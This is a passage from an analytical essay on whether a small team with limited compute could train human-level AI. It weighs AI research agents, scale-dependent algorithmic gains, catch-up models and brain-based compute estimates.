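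Agents with more compute did better on another track of the contest, where people can change the optimizer and a few settings to reach the target in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in May when agents based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 runs. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, used chips that would otherwise have been idle. The best agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. The work took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost around $42,000 at $3 an hour.

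People have since moved ahead again, perhaps with help from AI. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 newer models. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps after almost nine days. That was 82% of the way from the starting point to the human record, which implies a record of about 2,600 steps.

Newer evidence is more favorable to agents. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, a skill that determines how much a researcher can learn from limited compute. Their eight research tasks included choosing the best training text from a large, messy collection. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same second model always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computation on one H100.

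Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks with the same coding model. They compared models with the best human attempt on each task. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 chip-hours to reach their final score and a model reached it in 20, the model had a multiplier of 2.

Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

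A thousand attempts of this size would cost about $280,000 with Opus 5.5 and about $9 million with experts. Anyone can pay to use the model, so a few people could run a research program that used to need a large staff.

A multiplier of 2.3 means that a team gets its answer in less than half the time on the same chip, but not that 100 chips do the work of 230. The models' final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no recent acceleration. Opus 5.0 lost about half its advantage on four tasks when Jaffe and Sherburn didn't tell it how they would score its work, though that drop was not statistically significant.

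Contest entries can be timed and TasteVal has a test set, but nobody has a reliable measure of whether an unusual new learning method is on the way to general intelligence. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for the missing program. On Byrnes's account, such a method would look irrelevant until shortly before it worked. An agent that is very good at improving a score therefore can't do much for a team that doesn't know what to measure.

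Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the models' final submissions by how original they were. Most submissions combined or tuned known methods, and none contained a newly invented component. They found none in about 1,600 other experiments either. But the human experts' submissions didn't contain any, so 40 hours on one chip may not be enough to invent one.

Other research suggests that AI models are weak at choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the published literature up to 2025 and compared their research proposals with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models were about as good as people at picking broad directions but much worse at picking specific approaches. But this test rewards predicting what other researchers will do, and the missing program would be something most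 of them didn't think of.

### A startup with an unreleased model

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used AI to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed it in 2008, and specialists had worked on it for years.

The conjecture is about how much quantum computers can gain when their input is random. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of 0s and 1s, and we count how many times it looks at the string. If a quantum computer looks T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial has a bit with a noticeable influence on its value, unless that value hardly varies. In the polynomial 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.1b, for example, flipping the bit a changes the value by 0.5,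 while flipping b changes it by only 0.1.

If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter. It can then estimate the probability that the quantum computer outputs "yes", without exponentially more looks at the input than the quantum computer needs. PSI's proof shows that when the polynomial's value varies by a fixed amount, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the degree.

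PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system found a complete proof on the third day of a run, using many copies of an Anthropic model that is not publicly available. The proof passed a check in Lean. PSI then ran the system on related problems, and the system improved the result twice. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), a single PSI employee, David Turturean, developed the system, and AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof. Turturean reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it.

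This is strong evidence that agents can replace a lot of expert labor. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) says that some researchers had built their whole research programs around the conjecture. Aaronson was surprised that the large set of proofs OpenAI released a few weeks earlier didn't include it, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it. If he's right, a startup solved a problem that one of the richest laboratories had tried and failed to solve.

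But the startup relied on tools that not everyone can buy. PSI built its own system around the Anthropic model, and Aaronson doesn't know how much of the credit belongs to that system and how much to the model. If most of the credit belongs to the model, PSI's success depended on a large laboratory's decision to give it access, much as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on Anthropic.

Finding a proof also differs from finding a learning method. The system had an exact statement to prove and could check its reasoning in Lean, which takes little compute. Testing a learning method requires training a model with it, and a more capable method might need a larger test. Agents can reduce the number of experiments by choosing them well, but nobody has shown that they can eliminate experiments entirely.

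Large laboratories can also use better agents than the public can, and they can test far more ideas. The thousand TasteVal attempts above would use up to 40,000 chip-hours. A team with 300 chips would need more than five days to supply that much, while a company with 100,000 chips has that many chip-hours available every 24 minutes. Each attempt has to run its experiments one after another, so the company couldn't finish in 24 minutes, but it could run about a hundred such sets of attempts at once. A small team would have to rely on a better idea of where to look, as Brunborg did in a contest where hardly anyone was short of chips.

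## Does a better method help a small team as much as a large laboratory?

A company with 100,000 chips has about 330 times as much computing power as a team with 300. If a new method lets both of them train a model with a tenth of the computation, the company is still 330 times ahead. If only the team has the method, the company is still 33 times ahead. To overtake the company through a better method alone, the team would need one that cuts the computation by a factor of more than 330, and the method would have to work that well at the scale the team can run.

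This last requirement is a problem because the improvements that save the most compute in large training runs have tended to save much less in small ones.

### How one method can save 3 times or 32 times the compute

Researchers compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If the old method needs 100 units of compute and the new one needs 25, the gain is 4. Some methods have about the same gain in every training run, while others, called scale-dependent improvements, have a gain that grows with the amount of compute.

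Here is an invented example. A model's excess error is the part of its error that more training could remove. Suppose it equals C^(−0.10) under an old method and C^(−0.12) under a new one, where C is the amount of compute, in units that make the two methods equally good at C = 1. (Researchers call formulas like these scaling laws, and they fit real language models well.) To match what the old method does with C units, the new method needs D units, where

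D^(−0.12) = C^(−0.10), so D = C^(0.10/0.12) = C^(5/6)

gain = C / D = C^(1/6)

At 1,000 units the gain is about 3, and at a billion units it is about 32. Below the crossing point the new method is worse, so someone with a thousandth of a unit would need about three times as much compute to match the old method.

Now suppose a small team has 1,000 units and a laboratory has a billion.

| | Small team | Laboratory |
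|---|---|---|
| Excess error with the old method | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Excess error with the new method | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 3 | 32 |

If the team keeps the new method secret, its error is still more than three times the laboratory's. To match the laboratory, it would need about 32 million units, or 32,000 times what it has. If both use the method, the difference between their errors shrinks slightly, from 0.38 to 0.35, but the ratio of the team's error to the laboratory's grows from 4 to 5.2.

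### Where the gains in language models came from

In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

Researchers started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one improvement at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. It needed 1.44 times as much without the newer way of marking word order, 1.67 times as much without the better optimizer, and 1.87 times as much when the step that rescales the network's internal numbers was moved back to its older position. Newer schedules for how fast the model learns made almost no difference.

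They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one word at a time and was the standard kind of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the Transformer should be 21.7 times more efficient, but a direct comparison found it was only 7.9 times more efficient. The researchers explain the gap by imagining a modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T. It would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't fit the old engine, so the swap makes the modern engine look more important than it was.

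Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights for each token brings the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the rest by training LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes. The LSTM's excess loss fell as C^(−0.067) and the Transformer's as C^(−0.093). By the same arithmetic as in the invented example, the Transformer's gain grows as C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it. Extending these curves gives a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at the 2023 level, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

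The other large gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing extra compute between a bigger model and more data, but the rule gave too much to the model. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that the two should grow together. The mistake made little difference at the sizes OpenAI had tested, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale.

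Together with the smaller improvements, this brings the total gain to a factor of about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings. The two scale-dependent changes account for 10.4 of those doublings, or 88%. The 22,000 figure is 6.5 times larger than this total, and Parker Whitfill of METR has argued that it is about ten times too high.

The large-scale figures are extrapolations. The biggest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the researchers extended their curve about 65,000-fold to reach 2023. Over that range, an error of 25% either way in the difference between the two exponents could put the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Better settings might also narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, since few people have tried to scale up LSTMs. Still, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in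 every variation the researchers tried, and Ho's group had independently estimated the Transformer's advantage in 2017 at about 60-fold.

They may even have understated how much depends on scale. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design that routes each token through only part of the network, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two newer studies. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates disagree, but in both studies the gain kept growing with compute.

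Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small developers have. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. But a modern chip does 10¹⁶ FLOP in under a minute. A team with 300 chips could do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, which is well inside the range where the Transformer has a huge advantage over the LSTM. By the fitted curves, a laboratory using 1,000 times as much compute on LSTMs as the team would have reduced its compute needs by a factor about seven times as large as the team's by switching to the Transformer. That makes it harder for the team to catch up, but it's a much smaller handicap than the thousandfold difference in compute.

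### What small tests miss

Scale dependence also makes good methods harder to recognize. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on two scaled-down copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and about 110 million weights. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and measured the compute-equivalent gain over a plain version. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

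| Method | What it does | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Marks word order by rotating the queries and keys | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory by sharing keys and values | 0.67 | 0.93 |
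| Sparse attention | Connects each word to only some of the earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention and sparse attention made the smaller model's performance noticeably worse but barely affected the larger one's. Someone who tested them only on the smaller model would probably have rejected them, yet multi-query attention later became common in large models because it makes them much faster to run.

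Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and the runs were shorter than a full training run, which would have taken about 600,000 steps. The reported gains also don't quite fit the reported losses. In the larger model, both attention methods ended with a lower loss than the plain version, which should mean a gain above 1.

In the same table, combining three helpful methods gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model and only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one. Forethought cites a study with a similar result for data, in which filtering out bad training text helped at small scale but hurt when there was enough compute. So some methods help teams with fewer chips more, but this advantage shrinks as a team adds compute, which makes them a poor way to overtake a large laboratory.

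Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve, objects that researchers can spot a scale-dependent method without a giant training run by testing it at a few small sizes and extending the curve, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies for the Chicago group that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to see which methods improve with scale but more than most independent researchers have.

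A team with 300 chips could run an experiment of that size to test its ideas, but each one would take up much or all of its cluster. A company with far more chips might not need to be as clever. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly written one would be easy to notice today, since it might still beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000.

DeepSeek, which had less compute than Meta, trained DeepSeek-V3 with about one-eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1, a comparable model, and on somewhat worse chips. Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. DeepSeek could use them because it had about seven times as many chips for the training run as the largest small team considered here.

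### How much of the frontier's lead comes from compute

The studies so far measure loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at test scores instead. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Then they fitted this formula:

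log-odds of a right answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The "period" term covers progress that everyone shared, the "developer" term covers whatever a company does better than others with the same compute, and the "model" term covers the rest. In this formula, ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

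In the data from Mertens and colleagues, the best model in the early part was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% after a correction for guessing. The best in the last part was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, while shared progress had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The researchers attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

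They found much larger differences in efficiency below the frontier. Microsoft, known for small models trained on carefully chosen text, got as much from its compute as small developers would have got from 60 times more. For DeepSeek the figure was only 2.3. Among models from the same company, those in the top tenth for efficiency used their compute at least 41 times as efficiently as those in the bottom tenth.

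The compute needed for a score of just 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. This is encouraging for a small team that wants to match a two-year-old result with far less compute. But some of these savings depend on larger models. The 50-fold figure is based on Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a bigger model and training it further on the bigger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The figure appears to leave out the compute used to train the bigger model.

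The frontier result has some weaknesses too. The compute figures for the largest closed models are outside estimates, although leaving those models out didn't change the overall pattern. The data stop in March 2025, and they exclude reasoning models because nobody could measure how much compute these models use while working out an answer. That exclusion may be the study's biggest gap. DeepSeek-R1 used about a thousandth of the training compute that Mertens and colleagues assign to GPT-4.5, and it did far better at competition mathematics. When they added ten reasoning models, compute mattered somewhat less at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

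A new training method can sometimes let a smaller model beat a much larger one, at least on some tasks. But the large laboratories could use the same method with more compute, as they usually do.

### Catching up without overtaking

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that a small team's disadvantage could shrink over time even without a breakthrough. The paper compares a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on training every year, with a frontier developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Each year, both benefit from chips that do 1.4 times as much per dollar and algorithms that are 2.8 times as efficient. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's about 14-fold.

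In their model, loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where 1.7 is a floor that no model can get below. The frontier model approaches the floor first, but then it has little left to gain, and the meek model gets closer. The gap between them is widest after

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.6) ≈ 3.3 years

counting from the time when both developers had the same budget. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach's group measured for the Transformer a few months later, the same formula gives about 5.6 years. After that the gap shrinks toward zero.

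The argument assumes that better algorithms help both developers equally, which the scaling experiments call into question. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the earlier papers, reply in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that scale-dependent gains act as if the frontier developer's spending were growing faster. The meek developer then catches up later, but still catches up as long as it keeps getting some of the progress. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also say they are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that are not in human text.

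A bigger problem is that a tiny difference in loss can still matter a great deal. Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, but never closes on many measures without a limit. In chess, for example, any cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so on that measure the phone has caught up with the best chess computers. But it still loses to them, and the difference in their ratings can keep growing.

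The length of the tasks an AI can finish has no obvious limit either. If an AI gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps for an AI that fails at 1% of steps and about 690 for one that fails at 0.1%, even though their error rates differ by less than one percentage point. In the invented example above, the new method slightly narrowed the difference between the team's error and the laboratory's but widened the ratio, and the ratio determines how many times longer a task one can finish than the other.

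Fogelson and colleagues think some abilities will spread widely while others stay with a few rich developers. Some abilities matter once they pass a fixed threshold, such as helping a novice carry out a dangerous procedure, and a developer with a small fixed budget may eventually reach that threshold. But a sudden leap requires being first, and in this model such a developer gets closer and closer to the frontier without ever passing it.

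### If compute stopped growing

A team that can't afford more chips is in the position the whole industry would be in if compute stopped growing. It can improve only through better methods, better data and more work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares two simple models of how an AI's capability depends on algorithms and compute. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In the other, which the paper presents as an extreme case, capability is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

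Suppose T stays at 10 while A rises from 5 to 10 and then to 1,000. In the usual model, capability goes from 50 to 100 and then to 10,000. In the extreme case, it goes from 50 to 100 and stays there without more chips. If real methods are closer to the extreme case, even a brilliant team would soon run out of ways to improve its system on the same hardware.

But past improvements may have favored large scale because developers were scaling up. People who expect ten times more compute next year have more reason to look for methods that will work well with it than for methods that work well with what they have now. A team that knew its compute was fixed might find improvements that everyone else had ignored. Brunborg's sixfold speedup in the NanoGPT contest came from people working under this kind of limit.

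Forethought also sees arguments on both sides. Progress at a fixed amount of compute has probably been slower than the usual estimates imply, so we should expect less of it in future. But each new level of compute may make new methods worth discovering, and we can't tell from the past how many there will be. If so, many good methods might remain to be found even after compute stopped growing at a very high level, though people with very little compute couldn't use them.

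Cunningham and colleagues also calculated whether AI could speed up its own development without more compute or people. They measure ability with Epoch AI's index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds around 6.5 points, and in the past that gain in efficiency has taken about 2.7 times as much research effort. So for AI to keep speeding up its own development, each point has to raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

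Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is about 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic said in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, up from roughly no effect 16 points earlier, and 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the effect may be smaller than 9%, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising. The calculation is very rough, and it describes large laboratories, which run many experiments. A small team would need a much stronger effect to make up for having fewer chips to test its AI's ideas on.

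### Does any of this apply to a different method?

Byrnes doesn't dispute most of this evidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he uses the scaling experiments to explain why progress in language models looks so fast. If developers had switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips, their models would still seem to gain more and more from better algorithms, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale.

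Byrnes checked his view against Karpathy's nanochat. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and by early 2026 nanochat could match it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software that makes fuller use of the chips for 2.5, and better data for 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his view is consistent with the total.

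He then argues that the method he expects would differ from language models in two ways that help a small team. Its abilities wouldn't depend on training data, so better data wouldn't give large companies an advantage. It would also need very little compute to train, so people could test ideas much faster.

He is right that these patterns don't have to hold for other methods. The exponents describe systems that learn to predict text, and the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers shows that a new design can change them. Nobody can use the language-model data to predict how a brain-like method would improve with compute. The method might therefore depend on scale even more than the Transformer does, which would be worse for a small team.

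The evidence that small improvements add up to less than a factor of ten supports Byrnes's view that people soon get close to the best version of a method. But it also counts against him if the first version uses about a thousand times more compute than necessary, as Greenblatt expects, because small improvements wouldn't be enough to close that gap. The team would need another discovery as big as the Transformer, or enough chips to run the wasteful version. KataGo is a partial exception, since Wu combined many small improvements and better engineering to cut compute fiftyfold, but that was for a single board game.

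The jump he needs is also unusually large. He expects training to take 2 × 10²² FLOP, a five-hundredth of what DeepSeek-V4 took. Just to match that model, the new method would need a 500-fold gain at a scale where all the improvements in Gundlach's reconstruction add up to about a 3,400-fold gain over a 2012 design. Measured in doublings, a single discovery would have to be worth about three-quarters as much as that decade of progress, and it would be starting from today's methods instead of an LSTM.

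Byrnes would probably call this the wrong comparison, because he thinks language models will never do what his AI could do, however large they get. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this in their definition. If an old method stops improving at some level, no amount of compute will take it further, so the gain from a new method that gets past that level is effectively infinite. In that case, a small team could beat a company with 100,000 chips.

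There is little sign of such a ceiling so far. Scores on Epoch AI's index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. But the index combines tests that people wrote with language models in mind, and it might miss the kind of "figuring things out" that Byrnes means. Even if he is right, a company that learned the method and had 100,000 chips could train 10,000 versions in the two weeks that a team with ten chips would need to train one.

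## Could a human-level system be trained on a few chips?

A child learns to talk, reason and pick up new skills with one brain, which runs on about 20 watts. That is the best reason to think a human-level AI might need very little hardware. Turning it into an estimate requires figures for how fast a brain computes and how long it spends learning.

### From a brain to a bill

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about the first number for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Brains don't do arithmetic the way chips do, so he asked how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software.

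One of Carlsmith's methods is to count the brain's signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal passes through each one about 0.1 to 1 times a second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating them all takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that he isn't a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists disagree on this.

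Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and age 32. A thousand chips, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, could match that in a million seconds, or 12 days. At 40% of top speed and $3 per chip-hour, the run would take about a month and cost about $2 million.

| Assumed speed of the brain | FLOP in 32 years | Rental cost | Time on 300 chips |
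|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² | $21,000 | 1 day |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10²³ | $210,000 | 10 days |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ | $2.1 million | 3 months |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ | $21 million | 2.6 years |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ | $210 million | 26 years |

A small team could afford the compute in the middle estimate. Training the language model DeepSeek-V4 took about ten times as much. Closed laboratories don't publish their figures, but the outside estimate that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5 is roughly 4,000 times the middle estimate.

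The brain shows that something can learn this well with these resources, but not that people can find the method or that chips can run it as efficiently as cells do.

### Why Byrnes expects even less

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, would be enough to run an AI at human speed that is as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann was. The estimate is for running a finished AI, not training one, and it applies three years after people widely know how to build such an AI. The first version could need a lot more computing power.

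He uses Carlsmith's method with numbers near the low end. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses because the higher count seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk. He also thinks 0.1 signals a second per synapse is a better guess than 1, and that one FLOP per signal is enough. He calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a "very conservative upper bound", which is slightly more than the 8 × 10¹³ or so that an RTX 4090 can do.

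Byrnes also thinks that using the brain's learning method directly would take much less computation than simulating its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them takes far longer. Similarly, one programmer struggled to imitate the Super Nintendo, which ran at about 3 megahertz, perfectly on a 3,000-megahertz PC, while rougher imitations ran well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that using the brain's method directly could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, but admits that he gives no justification for that number.

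The chip also has to store what the AI knows. Byrnes guesses that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge a language model has. He thinks GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes and has about 100 times as much of this knowledge as a person, which would mean 1 gigabyte for that tenth and 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. An RTX 4090 could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, but 100 gigabytes would fit on a single H200.

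Byrnes says less about training. Raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had suggested that for AI the ratio might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference, except that the algorithms differ.

Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 24 years. *Foom & Doom 1* gives a lower estimate of a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Google's PaLM, another 2022 model, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is only 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which one card could do in a year. At the rental rates above, the run would cost between $5,000 and $40,000.

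These figures are roughly what the lowest brain estimates imply, so they aren't absurd. But they are 50 to 400 times lower than the middle estimate, and they assume that the method learns about as efficiently as a person. Byrnes thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation and make up for it with more chips. This is close to Greenblatt's objection.

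### What evolution already paid for

Evolution took several hundred million years to produce a newborn's brain, and that search required computation too. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) included this computation in a set of estimates of the compute needed to train "transformative AI", which she defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her estimates were for the methods of 2020, whose needs are easier to reason about than those of a method nobody has found.

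One of her estimates multiplies the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime by about 1,000, for several reasons. AI systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, had about 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with useful built-in knowledge, such as a sense of what faces look like. And things people make often cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to produce as their natural counterparts. The resulting 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $2 billion today.

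Even this seemed too low to Cotra. The AlphaStar run cost about $1 million, and she would have expected a company to have already paid for a run a few thousand times larger if it could transform the economy. According to Epoch AI, she gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5%. This is a good argument about known methods, but it doesn't rule out an algorithm that nobody has yet, since no company could have paid to train it.

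Her evolution estimate counts all the thinking that animals have done since the first neurons:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The typical animal here is a tiny worm, because these worms are so numerous. A team with 300 chips would need about two million times the age of the universe to do this much computation. Cotra gave this estimate a weight of 10%.

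The true figure could be higher. We could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so our history may make the search look easier than it usually is. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) review such criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and list this one as raising the estimate by a factor of up to a million. They also converted the sunlight that has reached Earth into FLOP at the efficiency of a human body, and got an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

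Nobody plans to repeat evolution, which tested random changes on whole animals and rewarded them for surviving, not for doing science. Researchers can reason about what went wrong, and training can work out which way to adjust every weight. But another of Cotra's estimates shows how expensive a search can be even when the thing to find is small. Suppose the search only has to find the 750 million bytes in a human genome. Each byte needs about one trial, each trial is five years of experience (1.6 × 10⁸ seconds), and the AI runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s:

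10¹⁶ × 1.6 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10³³ FLOP

That is a billion human lifetimes of computation, or about $2 quadrillion at today's prices. A shorter program would need fewer trials, but even a thousandth as many would cost about $2 trillion. A short program may therefore still be expensive to find. A small team could find one only if the researchers' understanding replaced nearly all of the blind search.

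Byrnes thinks a human-level system can be trained on a few chips. He accepts that evolution did some fine-tuning, for example in how the brain's parts connect, but thinks a small team of programmers could do the same through trial and error. The genome's small size gives this some support, though nobody knows how much trial and error it would take.

Six years of progress have also tested Cotra's numbers. Scott Alexander's review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that she was right about a lot, including how much companies would spend, but expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI estimates that their efficiency triples each year. Over six years, that is a gain of about 700 times, which would reduce her lifetime estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP to about 10²⁴. Training the largest K2-Horizon model took twice that, and the model hasn't transformed the economy.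 Her estimate was therefore probably too low for language models, although algorithmic gains also depend on scale.

Alexander also notes that Yudkowsky expected an entirely new kind of AI to make such calculations irrelevant, and that this had not happened by 2026. A brain-like method that needs little compute would be the change Yudkowsky had in mind, so we can learn little about it from the test.

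### Paying for the failures

The costs above are for one successful run. At the middle brain estimate, a team with 300 chips could complete about four full runs a year, so a hundred attempts would take 26 years and cost around $200 million. At Byrnes's figures, the same team could finish a run in six hours to two days and try hundreds of versions a year.

The team might not have to finish the bad runs. A two-year-old has used only about 6% of the computation in the 32-year total and already learns impressively. If the team could tell by then whether its AI was developing normally, it could drop a failure after about six days, for roughly $130,000. That would make the middle estimate much more manageable, but only if the right method looked promising early on, and Byrnes expects it to look unimpressive until quite late.

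### Do chips suit a brain-like method?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about the brain and AI hardware, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the practical limits of efficiency, and so is hard to beat. Yudkowsky had claimed in 2021 that it was about a million times less efficient than physics allows. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, called the Landauer limit. Cannell applies a similar minimum to every tiny stretch of wire that a signal crosses, and brains and chips are both mostly wiring. A synapse also does something closer to multiplication than to flipping a switch, and multiplication needs more energy.

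Two physicists disagree. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limits, because each one uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit. Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). A typical signal in the cortex uses enough energy to erase more than ten billion bits at that limit. Cannell answers that the Landauer limit for one bit is the wrong comparison, since the signal has to travel and the synapses have to process it.

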